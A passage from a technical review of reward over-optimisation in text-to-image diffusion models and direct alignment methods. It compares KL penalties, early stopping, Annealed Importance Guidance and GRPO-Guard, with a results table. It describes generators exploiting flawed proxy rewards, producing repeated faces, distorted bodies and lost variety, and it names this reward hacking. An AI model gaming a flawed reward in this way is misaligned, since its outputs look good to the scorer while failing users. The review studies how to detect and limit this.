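During training, a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the base model, but nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly for the finished images of a diffusion model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) instead penalises an upper bound, the squared difference between the tuned and original models' noise predictions, summed over the denoising steps. A simpler method is early stopping, in which the developer saves checkpoints during training and keeps one from before the images deteriorate.

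In May 2026 Liang and colleagues reported that a KL penalty and early stopping have much the same effect. The penalty made the reward rise more slowly, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images looked over-optimised in similar ways, with recurring styles and colours under preference rewards and missing backgrounds under GenEval. They concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long over-optimisation takes, and that early stopping is still necessary. They based this conclusion on how the images looked, not on ratings.

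Gao and colleagues had measured a similar effect in language models with a gold reward. Whatever the weight of the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so they left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

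A KL penalty can limit how far the proxy is optimised as well as slow training, because a penalised run eventually settles near the tilted distribution. This helps only if the tilted distribution is a good target. In the exploit example, a penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2, and a fully trained generator would end with a true quality of −0.39. A heavier penalty would prevent the decline but also reduce the gain, as happened with the single proxies of Coste and colleagues.

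Direct alignment methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. They train the language model directly on preference pairs, with a KL penalty built into the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same rise and fall in quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

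The penalty and early stopping both need a measure of true quality, the first to set its weight and the second to pick the best checkpoint. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that early stopping for image generators usually depends on someone inspecting images during training, which is hard to do at scale. They instead plotted held-out rewards against the training reward.

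### Keeping more variety at the same reward

Two methods can reach the same proxy reward with outputs of different quality, so a safeguard can improve quality at a given reward as well as choose when to stop. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, with a second network, the critic, estimating the value of half-finished images. They periodically reset the critic's active neurons, which they believe had overfitted to early training. At the same aesthetic score, this preserved ImageReward scores better than a KL penalty did. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimisation worse. The method does not use true ratings in training, but the evidence for it comes mainly from another learned reward and from example images.

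Jena and colleagues studied the loss of variety. Maximising a reward without limit leads to a single image per prompt even if the reward is perfect, so lost variety alone does not show that the reward is wrong. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, then compared three ways of keeping the tuned generator close to the original.

Tuning the KL penalty took a lot of compute because each of the eight weights tested, from 0.1 to 50, required a separate four-hour run on eight H100 GPUs. The right weight also depended on the generator. With PickScore, SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

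The other two methods need no retraining. One, LoRA scaling, multiplies the change that training made to the generator's weights by a number between 0 and 1. The researchers' own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the predictions of the two generators at each denoising step:

γ(t) × original prediction + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned prediction.

The original model's share, γ(t), falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end. Early steps mostly decide the composition and later steps add detail, so the original model provides variety and the tuned model refines the detail. By contrast, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling restrain all steps equally.

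Annealed Importance Guidance gave the best balance of reward and variety for both generators. The researchers measured variety by comparing the spread of 50 images per prompt with that of the original model, but measured reward with the same kind of learned scorers they had trained on. A study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes provides better evidence of true quality. Participants preferred the method to unrestrained training for both variety and image quality, and saw no loss of alignment with the prompt. The study did not compare the method with a KL penalty. A developer must still choose how quickly γ falls, but can do so by looking at images from a single trained model.

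### Over-optimisation in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method first used for language models. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapt it to image generators. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. Each image's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the denoising steps that produced above-average images more likely and those that produced below-average images less likely.

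GRPO has a built-in limit called clipping. For each step, it divides the step's probability under the updated generator by its probability under the generator that made the image, which gives a ratio ρ. If the image's reward is above average, the step stops influencing the update once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small margin. If the reward is below average, the step stops influencing the update once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

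Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the upper limit does not work in flow models. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. If Δ is the difference between the old and new generators' average result for the step, and z is the noise drawn, then

log ρ = −‖Δ‖²/(2s²) − Δ·z/s.

The last term averages zero and the other is always negative, so ρ usually stays below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit of 1 + ε. In their measurements, Flow-GRPO never clipped an update at this limit but often clipped at 1 − ε in the final denoising step, so clipping did not restrain the updates that made high-scoring images more likely. Update size also varied about 20-fold between steps.

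GRPO-Guard adds ‖Δ‖²/(2s²) back to log ρ and multiplies the result by s, which leaves −Δ·z. This term averages zero at every step, so the two limits work equally well. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps, which reduces the variation in update size to about 2.5-fold. The correction follows from the sampler's mathematics and needs no information about true quality.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO-Guard after the same number of training steps. The held-out score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the base model's score on the same metric, so the base model scores 1. This average is only a rough guide because ImageReward has no natural zero.

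| Generator and training reward | Training reward: base | GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Held-out score: GRPO | GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
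| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same training reward with a higher held-out score in every case. People also preferred its images, both for quality and overall, when they compared 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks. Part of the improvement may come from a lower learning rate, which was a third of the ordinary rate for Stable Diffusion and two-thirds for FLUX.1-dev.

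In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially on the text task. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher held-out score. This suggests that limiting individual updates can work better than keeping the whole generator close to its starting point.

The method did not remove the error in the reward. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion on GenEval, the held-out score ended 11% below the base model's, and they acknowledge that a flawed reward can still cause reward hacking.

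The PickScore run shows why a rising held-out score is not enough to decide when to stop training. Ordinary GRPO raised that score by 16%, but the generated faces looked almost identical across random seeds, and bodies had distorted proportions. The held-out rewards score one image at a time, so they cannot detect repeated faces, and they evidently did not penalise the distorted bodies enough.

### Human ratings that rose with the reward

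Strong optimisation does not always lower quality. Jin and colleagues trained their image generator on their reward model, Z-Reward, for 10,000 iterations, separately scoring realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and alignment with the prompt. All four scores rose steadily on 400 prompts kept out of training. Realism and aesthetics improved quickly at first, while alignment and plausibility rose more gradually.

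The blind comparison in which the net gain was 41.3 percentage points used the same 400 prompts, so human judgements of the outputs became more favourable as the reward rose. This is stronger evidence than a rise in held-out rewards because it does not depend on another learned scorer.

The reward's training data may help explain the result. Annotators scored each quality from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, using written criteria and 15 to 20 example images for each whole score. They then compared images for the same prompt and adjusted close scores. The reward model learned to match both the scores and the gaps between them. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry loss can keep falling as a model widens the gap between a winner and a loser, even when people consider the two images nearly equal. Jin and colleagues did not train a second generator on a Bradley-Terry version of the reward, so it is unknown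 how much this difference contributed.

The human comparison covers only the generator before training and the optimised version, so human preference could have peaked during training and then declined while staying above its starting level. Annotators would have to compare several checkpoints to find such a peak. They also judged only one image per generator for each prompt, which would not reveal a loss of variety like the repeated faces in the GRPO experiment.
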